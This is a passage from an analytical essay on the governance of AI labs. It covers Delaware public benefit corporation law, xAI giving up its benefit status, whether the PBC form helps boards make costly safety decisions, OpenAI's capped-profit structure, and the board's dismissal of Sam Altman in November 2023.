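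The same votes applied to a merger that would turn stockholders' shares into shares of an ordinary company. In 2013, a PBC also needed two thirds of each class to reword its stated benefit. A majority is now normally enough, so a company can keep the name "PBC" while adopting a weaker mission. Rewording is not unusual. Anthropic, for example, changed its benefit clause after 2021.

The 2020 changes were partly meant to make the form easier to adopt. The original law let stockholders who opposed becoming a PBC have the Court of Chancery set a fair price for their shares, which could be costly for the company. The legislature abolished that right in 2020. A company may also be more willing to adopt a form it can leave. But an easy exit is a disadvantage for anyone relying on the form to restrain a lab, because the lab will be under the most pressure to leave when pursuing its mission costs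 it the most money.

Stockholders generally cannot drop the status on their own, because Delaware's ordinary rules require the board to approve a change to the certificate before stockholders vote on it. Whoever chooses the directors can therefore protect the status or help remove it.

A company's charter can make it harder to drop public benefit status. Section 102(b)(4) of Delaware's corporation law allows a charter to require a larger vote than the statute does for any corporate action. A lab could require the votes of 80 percent of the stock to change its benefit clause, and Delaware law would then require the same 80 percent to remove that rule. The charter could also give one class of shares a veto. An earlier version of Anthropic's charter set special voting thresholds for changing the terms of its trust, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post.

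Without such a provision, the outcome can depend on who holds the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its founders' company 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. If dropping PBC status is one of those matters and the charter sets no higher bar, the founders alone can decide the stockholder vote. Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting Class N shares. The 2013 rule would have given them a separate vote on dropping PBC status, but the current PBC provisions do not.

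Section 363 once contained these voting rules. It now has one sentence, which bars a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a PBC, so a charity cannot become part of a for-profit lab that way.

### xAI leaves the form

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, gave up its benefit status in less than 15 months. It was a Nevada company, so Delaware's voting rules did not apply.

X.AI Corp. was formed on March 9, 2023, according to the *Filing History* (2023) on SilverFlume, Nevada's business registry. Its benefit status became widely known only later that year, when the news site The Information reported on a late-November filing, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Adopts A For-Profit Benefit Corporate Structure*. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* says xAI had the status from incorporation, but the registry's list of filings does not show whether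 it did.

xAI stated its aim in the model statute's terms, as a "material positive impact" on society and the environment overall. Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment and a published report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. If xAI adopted the status only in November 2023, it may have dropped it before its first report was due.

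Nevada records show that xAI had dropped its public benefit corporation status by May 9, 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI. The change went largely unnoticed for more than a year. Fortune (2025) still listed xAI as a public benefit corporation on May 5, 2025, and the company's lawyers described it as one in a lawsuit that month. CNBC later found the change in the records and reported it. In May 2026, Musk announced that xAI would stop being a separate company and become part of SpaceX, according to Mint's *Elon Musk is dissolving his AI company. What that means*.

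These reports don't explain why xAI dropped its public benefit status or show that it behaved differently afterwards. But a leading lab was able to drop the status without the public noticing, even under a law with stricter reporting rules than Delaware's. Anthropic could hardly do this unnoticed now, because a listed company must inform its stockholders before they vote on a change to its charter.

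### The record so far

PBCs are still a tiny part of the stock market, though their number has grown, according to CNA. The software company Veeva Systems, which went public as an ordinary corporation in 2013, became a PBC in 2021, after Delaware had lowered the vote required to convert to a majority. The online marketplace Etsy decided against converting in 2017, partly because the law was uncertain. All the PBCs listed before Anthropic's share sale were much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, so they offer little guidance on how the form works under the pressures a leading lab faces.

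Some public benefit missions are easier to check than others. Warby Parker promises access to products and services that promote vision and eye health, and an outsider could at least count the people who received glasses. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo advise companies to choose a benefit narrower than the general good that the law already requires, but broad enough to let them change their methods, such as providing schoolchildren with nutritious meals. The AI labs' promises to benefit humanity are much closer to the general good, which makes it harder for a stockholder to prove neglect.

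It is also hard to know how many PBCs meet their reporting duty, because Delaware does not require them to publish their statements. If a researcher finds no report from a private company, the company may have failed to write one or may have sent it only to stockholders.

Enforcement is easier to assess because lawsuits leave public records. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that no court had held a Delaware PBC liable for failing to pursue its mission, and that legal scholars could not find any case brought to enforce such a mission. *Drakes Landing* did not change this, because the plaintiffs wanted a better financial deal and lost.

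There have probably been no cases because few people qualify to sue, and those who do would usually be spending their own money to make their shares less valuable. It is also possible that boards have respected their missions. Anthropic's listing makes it much easier to qualify, since a group of employees or activists with about 18,000 shares could now do so, but it does not change the financial disincentive to sue.

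## The founders' argument that the form helps in a crisis

No stockholder has yet won a case on behalf of a PBC's mission, but AI founders mostly wanted the form as protection against stockholders who might sue over lost profit. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, told Stanford students in February 2024 that the founders had also considered a nonprofit, a limited liability company and an ordinary corporation (transcript in Stanford eCorner, *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI*, 2024). They chose a PBC because it could issue shares and sell products while leaving them "somewhat legally protected from shareholder lawsuits", though she called the protection "not perfect". As an example, she said Anthropic would hold back a future model, Claude 7, if it was not sure the model was as safe as it wanted, and that doing so at an ordinary corporation would carry a much bigger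 risk of trouble with shareholders.

Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who is married to Amodei, made the argument more sharply in Cold Takes' *What AI companies can do today to help*, writing that an ordinary corporation might face a lawsuit for holding back AI that could cause a global catastrophe. He disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic and held equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He also saw other obstacles to a costly safe decision, because stockholders can replace the board, and angry employees and investors will ask what has happened to the value of their shares.

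At OpenAI, the argument was about takeovers. Engadget reported that someone inside the company said PBC status would give it "even more flexibility to say 'thanks for calling and have a nice day'" to a rival that tried to buy it.

### DeepMind's "global interest company"

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, wanted a comparable structure but needed an owner's consent. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale. They later tried to spin the lab out as a global interest company, as Suleyman called it in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. The law would have required the company to consider all stakeholders in its decisions. Its charter would have included an ethics and safety mission for developing artificial general intelligence, and it could have spent much of its income on scientific and social projects. It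 was to be a company limited by guarantee, a British form that has members instead of stockholders and is common among charities.

Suleyman attributes the plan's failure to a separate experiment, an outside ethics board that Google had announced. Its nine members could advise but not block anything. Critics objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over past remarks about gay and transgender people. Members resigned, and the board collapsed within a week. Google's parent company, Alphabet, expected the same thing to happen at a global interest company and "got cold feet". Google later absorbed DeepMind completely.

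Suleyman was on one side of that negotiation, and Alphabet had a further reason to refuse, because agreeing would have meant giving up control of a very valuable lab. Anthropic's founders avoided the problem by choosing their legal form before they had outside owners to persuade.

Suleyman's next company, Inflection AI, was a PBC. When it raised $1.3 billion in 2023, Calcalist's *Can AI Public Benefit Corporations truly serve the public?* asked what the benefit was and who would receive it. Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff the following year, which PBC status did not prevent because the duty it places on directors does not stop employees from leaving.

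### Permission and obligation

The statement that PBC status helps a lab act safely could mean that the form permits directors to choose safety at stockholders' expense, or that it obliges them to. Amodei claimed only that it permits them to, since the example began with Anthropic deciding to hold a model back. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) similarly describes the form as one that "allows" the board to pursue stockholders' interests and other people's at the same time.

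The argument from permission has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a crisis, the safe choice costs stockholders money.
2. Directors of an ordinary corporation risk liability if they make that choice.
3. PBC status removes the risk.
4. Directors of a PBC will therefore make the safe choice more often.

### What the safe choice costs

The argument for PBC status depends on cases where safety and commercial success conflict, because only then would directors need protection from stockholders for being careful. Anthropic's founders, however, have said that the two go hand in hand. The company's 2026 prospectus describes AI capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

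There are good reasons to expect exceptions. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic attributes its revenue growth to new models and considers a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases essential to staying at the frontier. Anthropic also told investors that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, about 45 percent more than the previous quarter. A delay that set Anthropic back by one such quarter of growth would reduce its revenue by roughly $5 billion a quarter until it caught up. Its bills would not fall to match, because it has agreed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft more than $250 billion for computing regardless of how much it uses.

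Caution can also save stockholders money, because an accident would bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. But some of the benefit of one lab's caution goes to other labs. Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any leading developer could cause a backlash against the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careful lab's stockholders could therefore pay for a delay and still be hurt by a competitor's accident. Stockholders most clearly lose from the safe choice when the harm it prevents would fall on outsiders and the company would survive it.

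### Where an ordinary board is in danger

The business judgment rule protects directors of an ordinary corporation, so they have little to fear from a lawsuit over a delayed product. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that some scholars therefore consider the PBC form nearly redundant.

The protection extends to some eccentric decisions. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a minority stockholder sued because Philip Wrigley, the president and majority owner of the Chicago Cubs, refused to install lights at the ballpark. The Cubs were the only major league baseball team that played no night games at home. The stockholder alleged that Wrigley thought baseball was a daytime sport, worried about the effect of night games on the neighborhood, and did not care about the lost ticket sales. An Illinois appeals court dismissed the case because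 the complaint alleged no fraud, illegality or conflict of interest. The judges also reasoned that the refusal could serve the business, because a declining neighborhood might eventually hurt attendance and the value of the ballpark.

The craigslist case, *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), had the opposite outcome. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster together owned most of craigslist, a classified-advertising company, and ran it largely as a community service, charging for very few advertisements. eBay had bought about 28 percent of the shares in 2004, and in 2007 it launched a competing site in the United States. Newmark and Buckmaster responded with a poison pill, a plan that lets other stockholders buy cheap new shares if someone acquires too many. They said they wanted to protect craigslist's culture from whoever owned the company after their deaths. They also offered new shares on terms that reduced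 eBay's stake.

William Chandler, then the head of the Delaware Court of Chancery, canceled both measures. He held that directors who choose a for-profit corporation must try to promote its value for stockholders, and cannot use a poison pill to defend a mission that openly rejects that aim. But he did not order craigslist to charge more for its advertisements.

The two cases suggest that an ordinary board gets into legal trouble when it uses its powers against stockholders and cannot connect its reasons to the company's long-term value. Holding back Claude 7 would be much more like refusing to install lights, because the board would be running the business and its lawyers could easily explain how a disaster would hurt the company. A board would be closer to craigslist's position if it adopted a poison pill to stop a careless owner from acquiring a lab and said it did so for humanity's sake,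 whatever the effect on stockholders.

### The sale of Twitter

A takeover offer can put an ordinary board in danger because stockholders can compare the board's decision with a specific sum of money. *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo, 2023) examines Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Musk paid $54.20 a share, about 38 percent more than the price before news of the deal emerged, and the other stockholders gained about $10.3 billion from the premium. Holders of 98.6 percent of the shares approved the sale.

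The law professor Stavros Gadinis has said that Twitter's directors could not have refused such an offer. Bebchuk and colleagues disagree. Twitter had a poison pill, and Delaware law let the board reject Musk's offer at any time before it signed the agreement, either because the price was too low or because he threatened the company's culture. The Revlon rule obliged the directors to consider higher offers only after they signed.

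But that freedom depends on the directors' reason for refusing. According to a reply to the study in the National Law Review, the outcome was unsurprising because Delaware law limits how far ordinary directors may consider anyone besides stockholders. If the directors had believed that the price was generous and the company would prosper, but refused $10.3 billion only because they thought Musk would damage public debate, they would have invited a lawsuit that they could lose. PBC status could make a legal difference in such a case.

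It is much less clear that public benefit corporation status would have changed what Twitter's board did. The directors did not seek even informal promises from Musk about employees or the company's stated values. Paying $50,000 to each of the 3,700 people Musk dismissed a week after the sale would have cost $185 million, or 1.8 percent of the other stockholders' gain. Fear of liability cannot explain why the board did not even ask about Musk's plans. Its members had financial reasons to want the deal. The four top executives gained about $215 million from it, and the outside directors gained about $93 million. Bret Taylor, who chaired Twitter's board, later became chair of OpenAI's board.

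### How much legal risk the form removes

PBC status removes most of the risk of liability for putting safety first, but three risks remain. The safe harbor covers informed decisions by directors who have no conflict of interest, and *Drakes Landing* confirmed that they don't have to seek the highest price when they sell control.

JD Supra's *From Algorithms to Altruism* points out that the form itself exposes directors to a potential liability that ordinary directors do not have, because a large enough stockholder who is angry about a delay can sue over the balancing requirement. After *Drakes Landing*, such a claim would probably fail, but the directors would still have to answer it.

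Directors who act in haste may also lose the protection of the safe harbor, which applies only if they inform themselves. That takes time they may not have in a crisis. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, grossly negligent for approving its sale after a two-hour meeting. They had relied on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and had not seen the agreement. Directors of a lab who voted in similar haste to shut down a model might be no better protected in a PBC than in an ordinary corporation.

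PBC status also doesn't protect a company from securities claims. If a listed lab's share price fell after it withdrew a model, investors could claim that the company had misled them about the model's problems. The balancing requirement would be no defense, because the claim would be about the company's disclosures.

### Whether directors would choose differently

Even if PBC status removed all legal risk, directors might not make safer choices, because lawsuits are probably one of the smaller pressures on them. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) summarizes the usual worries: a lab needs money from investors, agreements with larger technology companies, and the cooperation of its founders and employee shareholders.

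Anthropic's seven founders held stakes worth nearly $150 billion in total at the IPO price, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). That is an average of about $21 billion each. If delaying a model reduced the share price by 10 percent, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper, whereas an ordinary director who delayed it in good faith would very probably owe no damages. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which reduces each founder's personal share of the loss to about $400 million. But they would still have a reason to want a higher share price, because a lower one would leave less for charity.

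The share sale was also expected to make thousands of employees millionaires on paper. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees and business partners with large stakes "superstakeholders", and predicts that they will push labs towards profit even where ordinary stockholders have little power. Directors can withstand a lawsuit more easily than the loss of the researchers who build the models. But Anthropic's staff may care more about safety than most, and so could push the other way.

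Stockholders can also vote the directors out or sell to someone who will. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales describe how takeover bids can erode a company's social commitments even when many stockholders share them. A bidder offers a high price because it plans to abandon a costly commitment. Each small stockholder knows that their own decision will not determine the result, so they take the money. Boards that expect such a bid abandon the commitment before it comes. PBC status lets directors oppose the bid, but it does not stop stockholders from replacing them. Anthropic's founders and trust have the votes to prevent that because the company created special shares for them.

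Competition affects even a board that cares only about the mission. If a lab withholds a dangerous model and a rival releases a similar one a month later, the public may gain very little. Fried and Reiter expect companies without mission-minded guardians to take the opportunities that careful ones give up. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, asked Boston 25 News whether the American labs would rethink their safeguards as Chinese models with fewer restrictions gained ground. Directors who weighed this honestly could still vote to launch. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic does not intend to slow down on its own.

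Anthropic is now under less pressure to raise capital than most labs. It sold about 956 million new shares in its offering, while existing holders sold fewer than 24 million, so nearly all the money went to the company (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the company has about $230 billion in cash and has indicated that it probably won't sell more shares for the foreseeable future. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the stronger finances would strengthen its resolve "to do the right thing". They at least give it more time to survive a delay. But Anthropic plans to spend about $900 billion on computing by 2045, which it can pay for only if revenue keeps growing or lenders remain confident.

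Some evidence comes from states with constituency statutes, which let the directors of ordinary corporations consider employees, customers and communities. Bebchuk and colleagues studied more than 100 companies that were acquired under such laws between 2000 and 2019. The companies' leaders were allowed to bargain for these groups but generally did not. Unlike PBCs, these companies had not chosen a public mission, and a sale is unusual because the directors are about to leave. Still, the study suggests that permission alone does not change much when stockholders and executives stand to gain.

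### No obligation to choose safety

The claim that PBC status obliges directors to choose safety is much weaker. Directors cannot legally ignore the public entirely, but the safe harbor protects an informed decision to launch as much as an informed decision to wait. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, scholars doubt that PBC laws can hold directors accountable for betraying the people the mission is meant to serve.

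Pioneers Post interviewed Fletcher, an expert, for *Is OpenAI impact washing by becoming a public benefit corporation?* (2024), before OpenAI's operating company became a PBC. He expected the form to require directors to make some attempt to limit AI's social harms, but he also expected a weaker commitment to the mission than under the nonprofit. He said powerful people can rewrite even the most firmly locked constitution "when push comes to shove".

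A binding obligation would need a more specific rule. For example, a charter could forbid the release of any model that an outside laboratory had found capable of helping untrained people make a pathogen, and let that laboratory sue to enforce the ban. The board would then have much less room for judgment, including when the rule turned out to be a mistake.

Fried and Reiter worry that directors who put a mission first may do too much, citing the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board with an independent majority that could override it to protect the social mission. In July 2021 that board announced that sales in Israel under the existing license would end. Several American states sold their Unilever securities in protest, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli license holder everything it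 needed to sell the ice cream there permanently. The directors hurt investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted. They had far more independence than a typical PBC's board, but the case shows why freedom to sacrifice profit is useful only to directors who can foresee how others will respond.

### What the form may change anyway

Defenders of the form can reply that directors rarely decide by estimating their chances in court. They argue with one another, and their legal duties affect which arguments sound acceptable. A PBC's director can say openly that a delay is worth its cost to stockholders because it makes people outside the company safer. A director of an ordinary corporation may have no convincing argument for the same delay if the company would probably escape blame for any harm. Hart and Zingales also think that boards often believe they must maximize profit even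 when the law does not require it. PBC status corrects that mistake, which could matter most in a crisis, when directors have no time to research the business judgment rule. This seems the best of the replies, though outsiders can hardly test it because board discussions are private.

The form may also attract people who will accept a costly decision. Karnofsky advised labs to choose employees and investors likely to support hard calls, and to tell them early what those calls might be. PBC status helps send that message, but it is a weak filter because the form is easy to adopt. A private lab can turn away an investor who cares only about returns, while a listed one cannot choose who buys its shares on the market. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that index funds, which buy shares automatically to match a market index, would purchase up to 30 percent of the shares in Anthropic's offering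 by the end of 2026. On the first day of trading, investors traded $86 billion worth of shares, more than the $81 billion the offering had raised.

Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that its decisions might conflict with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests", and asked them not to see the investment in "purely transactional terms". Anyone who bought shares after that has weak grounds to complain that the board put safety first. An ordinary corporation can give the same warning, but craigslist's experience suggests that a warning is not enough. eBay knew about craigslist's unusual attitude to profit when it bought its stake, and it still won in court. A PBC, by contrast, has its mission in its charter, and the law requires directors to weigh it.

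Investors have also reacted badly to the prospect of a board acting against their financial interests. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients called its general counsel, Brian Israel, to ask whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

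The prospectus gives the public no comparable assurance. It states that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). So a stockholder who objected to a profitable but dangerous launch would also have been warned.

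## How OpenAI's capped-profit structure worked, and what happened in November 2023

OpenAI warned its investors years before Anthropic's prospectus, and more bluntly. From 2019, its investment paperwork began with a large purple box stating that the business might never make a profit and had no obligation to do so. A later agreement said it would be wise for investors to see their money "in the spirit of a donation" (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024, *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*).

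OpenAI had estimated that building artificial general intelligence would take about $10 billion, according to its *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, explaining that no existing legal structure struck the right balance. The arrangement lasted until October 2025. It capped how much each investor could receive, gave a nonprofit's board control of the business, and put the mission ahead of profit in the operating agreements. A company could adopt any one of these features without the other two.

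### From the nonprofit down to the investors

OpenAI, Inc., a nonprofit founded in 2015, was at the top of the structure. It owned all of OpenAI GP LLC, a small company that ran the business on the nonprofit's behalf.

At first that business was OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. The general partner in such a partnership manages the business, while the limited partners share in the profits but have little say. OpenAI GP LLC was the general partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners. Early investors included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, who sat on the nonprofit's board. The partnership had about 100 employees in 2019.

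OpenAI later added another company beneath the partnership, and Microsoft invested in it. By the end of 2023, Microsoft owned 49 percent of that company and the partnership owned the majority, but OpenAI GP LLC also managed it. In September 2025, TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* described nearly the same chain, with a holding company in the partnership's place.

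Microsoft's 49 percent therefore gave it a claim on profits but no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board.

The nonprofit also had a tax reason to keep control. In a 2003 case about a hospital group, a federal appeals court wrote that courts presume a partnership mainly serves a nonprofit partner's exempt purpose when the nonprofit keeps control. Aprill and colleagues point out that OpenAI's tax filings went further than the rules required. According to the filings, the partnership agreement gave the nonprofit's purposes priority over other participants' profits and required any contract with the nonprofit to be at least as favorable to it as a deal between unrelated parties.

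### The profit cap

A capped investor received the smaller of two amounts:

payout = min(investor's share of distributions, cap × investment)

The cap limited how much an investor could receive in distributions, the money a business pays out to its owners. Any part of an investor's share above the cap went to the nonprofit. First-round investors were capped at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of distributions reached $1.4 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $400 million.

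OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor in advance and expected later caps to be lower. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently for new investors. The post also cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged.

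Ten such increases would raise a cap of 100 times to about 619 times (100 × 1.2¹⁰), so the maximum return on a $10 million investment would rise from $1 billion to about $6.19 billion. An investor who had just reached the cap in 2025 would give up nothing to the nonprofit afterwards unless their share of the distributions grew by more than 20 percent a year. Few investments grow that fast for long, but OpenAI's founders expected theirs to do so.

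The nonprofit stood to receive little unless OpenAI was extraordinarily successful. According to *The OpenAI governance transition*, the nonprofit's share of profits below the caps had reportedly shrunk to 2 percent by the end, because OpenAI kept selling capped interests to investors and giving them to employees. The financial columnist Matt Levine estimated that the caps added up to about $272 billion, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. The nonprofit would have received little until investors had collected most of that amount, then nearly all the profits after that. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had once predicted that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction" of the value would go back to the world. The October 2025 restructuring removed the caps, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

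### When a cap makes investors more careful

OpenAI also presented the cap as a safety measure, writing in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it removed the incentive to pursue unlimited profit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". Whether the cap removes that incentive depends on its size.

Suppose an investor has put $1 billion into a lab that must choose between two plans. Under the careful plan, the lab tests its model thoroughly and the investor is certain to receive $8 billion. Under the hasty plan, the investor has an even chance of receiving $20 billion or nothing. An investor who cares only about the average result prefers the hasty plan, because its average payout is $10 billion.

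| Cap on the $1 billion investment | Careful plan | Hasty plan, on average | Investor prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8 billion | $10 billion | Hasty plan |
| 100 times | $8 billion | $10 billion | Hasty plan |
| 16 times | $8 billion | $8 billion | Neither |
| 10 times | $8 billion | $5 billion | Careful plan |

With a cap of 100 times, the investor could keep up to $100 billion, so the cap has no effect on a gamble whose best outcome is $20 billion. With a cap of 10 times, a win pays only $10 billion and the gamble is worth $5 billion on average, so the investor prefers the careful plan. OpenAI's first-round cap would have done little to make investors cautious until the company was very valuable, while the later single-digit caps could have had more effect. The reported 20 percent rises would have weakened that effect quickly. After three of them, a cap of 10 times becomes 17.3 times,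 and the investor in the example prefers the hasty plan again.

Returns above the cap go to the nonprofit. With a cap of 10 times, the nonprofit gets nothing from the careful plan but has an even chance of $10 billion from the hasty one. The cap therefore shifts the financial incentive to choose the hasty plan from the investor to the nonprofit, whose directors must care about more than its income.

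A fixed cap can also give investors a reason to hurry. For someone who could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere, $1 billion in ten years is worth only about $386 million today. Once an investor expects to reach the cap, the payout can't grow to make up for a delay. Letting the cap rise each year solves this problem but also makes risky plans somewhat more attractive again.

### Control without stockholders

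The nonprofit controlled the company because it sat at the top of the corporate structure, and it would have had the same control without the profit caps. Its directors could act through OpenAI GP LLC to overrule the company's managers on anything, including whether to release a model. They could also put all the company's cash back into research and pay investors nothing. According to TechRepublic, the board could decide when OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence.

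Investors could not vote these directors out. OpenAI also allowed only a minority of the directors to hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time, and barred those with a stake from voting when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Delaware's PBC law is much less strict about directors who own stock.

In 2019 the board consisted of three employees, Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and five outsiders, among them Holden Karnofsky.

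The conflict rules did nothing to keep the directors informed about what was happening inside the company. Outside directors learned about the business mainly at meetings and from its executives.

### Mission before profit

The nonprofit's directors already owed their duty to its charitable purpose, and the operating agreements made that purpose the priority of the business beneath it too. Not For Private Gain quotes text stating that the company's duty to the mission and to the principles of the OpenAI Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Every investor and employee had to accept this, even if it meant losing some or all of their stake.

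OpenAI's agreements put the mission ahead of investors' interests, whereas PBC directors must balance competing interests. If delaying a launch by three months served the mission better but cost investors $300 million, OpenAI's directors did not have to decide whether the benefit was worth that much.

Ranking the mission first ruled out investors' profit as a reason in its own right, but OpenAI's directors still had to decide what the mission required. A director could argue, for example, that a quick launch served the mission by paying for research.

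The priority was also hard to enforce. Aprill and colleagues thought Delaware's attorney general had the most direct power to act. A court might let someone else sue, and directors who had lost their seats might have a claim, but neither seemed likely. Delaware tends to leave nonprofits alone, and state and federal regulators had little money for a fight with OpenAI. A gradual drift towards profit would be hard to prove, because no simple figure measures how well a business serves a charitable purpose.

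### The promise to stop and assist

One of the principles that the agreements placed above profit was a promise in the 2018 OpenAI Charter. If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI worried that competition in the last stages of development would leave no time for safety precautions. It left the details to later agreements, but said a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

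Keeping the promise could have cost investors much of the return they hoped for. OpenAI said in its 2019 announcement that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization even if investors received less or nothing. A PBC's directors could also support such a merger, but they would have to weigh the stockholders' loss, and the stockholders would normally get a vote.

OpenAI's directors still had plenty of room to avoid acting on the promise, because it applied only if they agreed that a rival was safety-conscious, shared OpenAI's values, and was both close to success and ahead of OpenAI. A lab's leaders seldom think all of this about a competitor. The Charter was also a statement of principles rather than a contract with other labs, so a rival had no obvious way to demand help. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project.

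### The board dismisses Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board used its most important power and dismissed Altman. It also removed Brockman from the board. The other four of its six members made the decision: Sutskever, the technology entrepreneurs Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who had recently co-written a report critical of OpenAI. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

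A majority of a Delaware charity's directors can usually remove the other directors, because the directors are commonly also the charity's members, who have the right to choose the board. The directors of an ordinary corporation could not have removed Altman and Brockman from the board.

The board's public statement gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). The statement gave no examples.

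The board's membership mattered as much as its powers in Altman's removal. Sutskever had wanted to remove Altman for at least a year but, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his sworn testimony in October 2025, he had not considered it feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

After discussions with the three outside directors, Sutskever wrote them a 52-page memo. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati.

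### Five days of pressure

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not make employees stay or investors keep supporting the company. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit unless he returned.

Within 24 hours, Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, had reportedly finished the legal work on a new subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and many of their colleagues, according to The American Bazaar. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also wanted changes to the way OpenAI was run. "Surprises are bad", he said (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*).

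Employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal endangered a planned sale of existing shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The profit caps were evidently high enough for those shares to be valuable. Aprill and colleagues suggest that the staff's protest letter might have meant more if its signers had not had a financial interest in selling their shares.

That weekend the directors considered merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had approached the other first. He recalled Dario and Daniela Amodei joining a call with the board and expressing excitement. He was very unhappy about the proposal, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and Toner seemed the keenest. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

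A merger with a safety-focused rival resembles the outcome OpenAI had accepted in principle in 2019. But nothing in Sutskever's account suggests that the directors thought Anthropic was about to build artificial general intelligence or that they were carrying out the Charter's promise.

At another meeting, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembered Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her answer makes sense for a nonprofit, which exists to serve a purpose and may conclude that its own company has become an obstacle to that purpose. Sutskever's own answer at the time was "definitely 'No'", though he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would be right.

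Sutskever then changed sides and supported Altman's return. He later testified, "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*).

Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal. Of the outside directors who had voted to remove him, Toner and McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor became chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined the board. Microsoft gained a nonvoting board observer.

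### The review

The new board formed a committee to investigate, which hired the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report. The firm found that the old board had "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). These findings are compatible, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it does not trust even if another board with the same evidence would have kept him.

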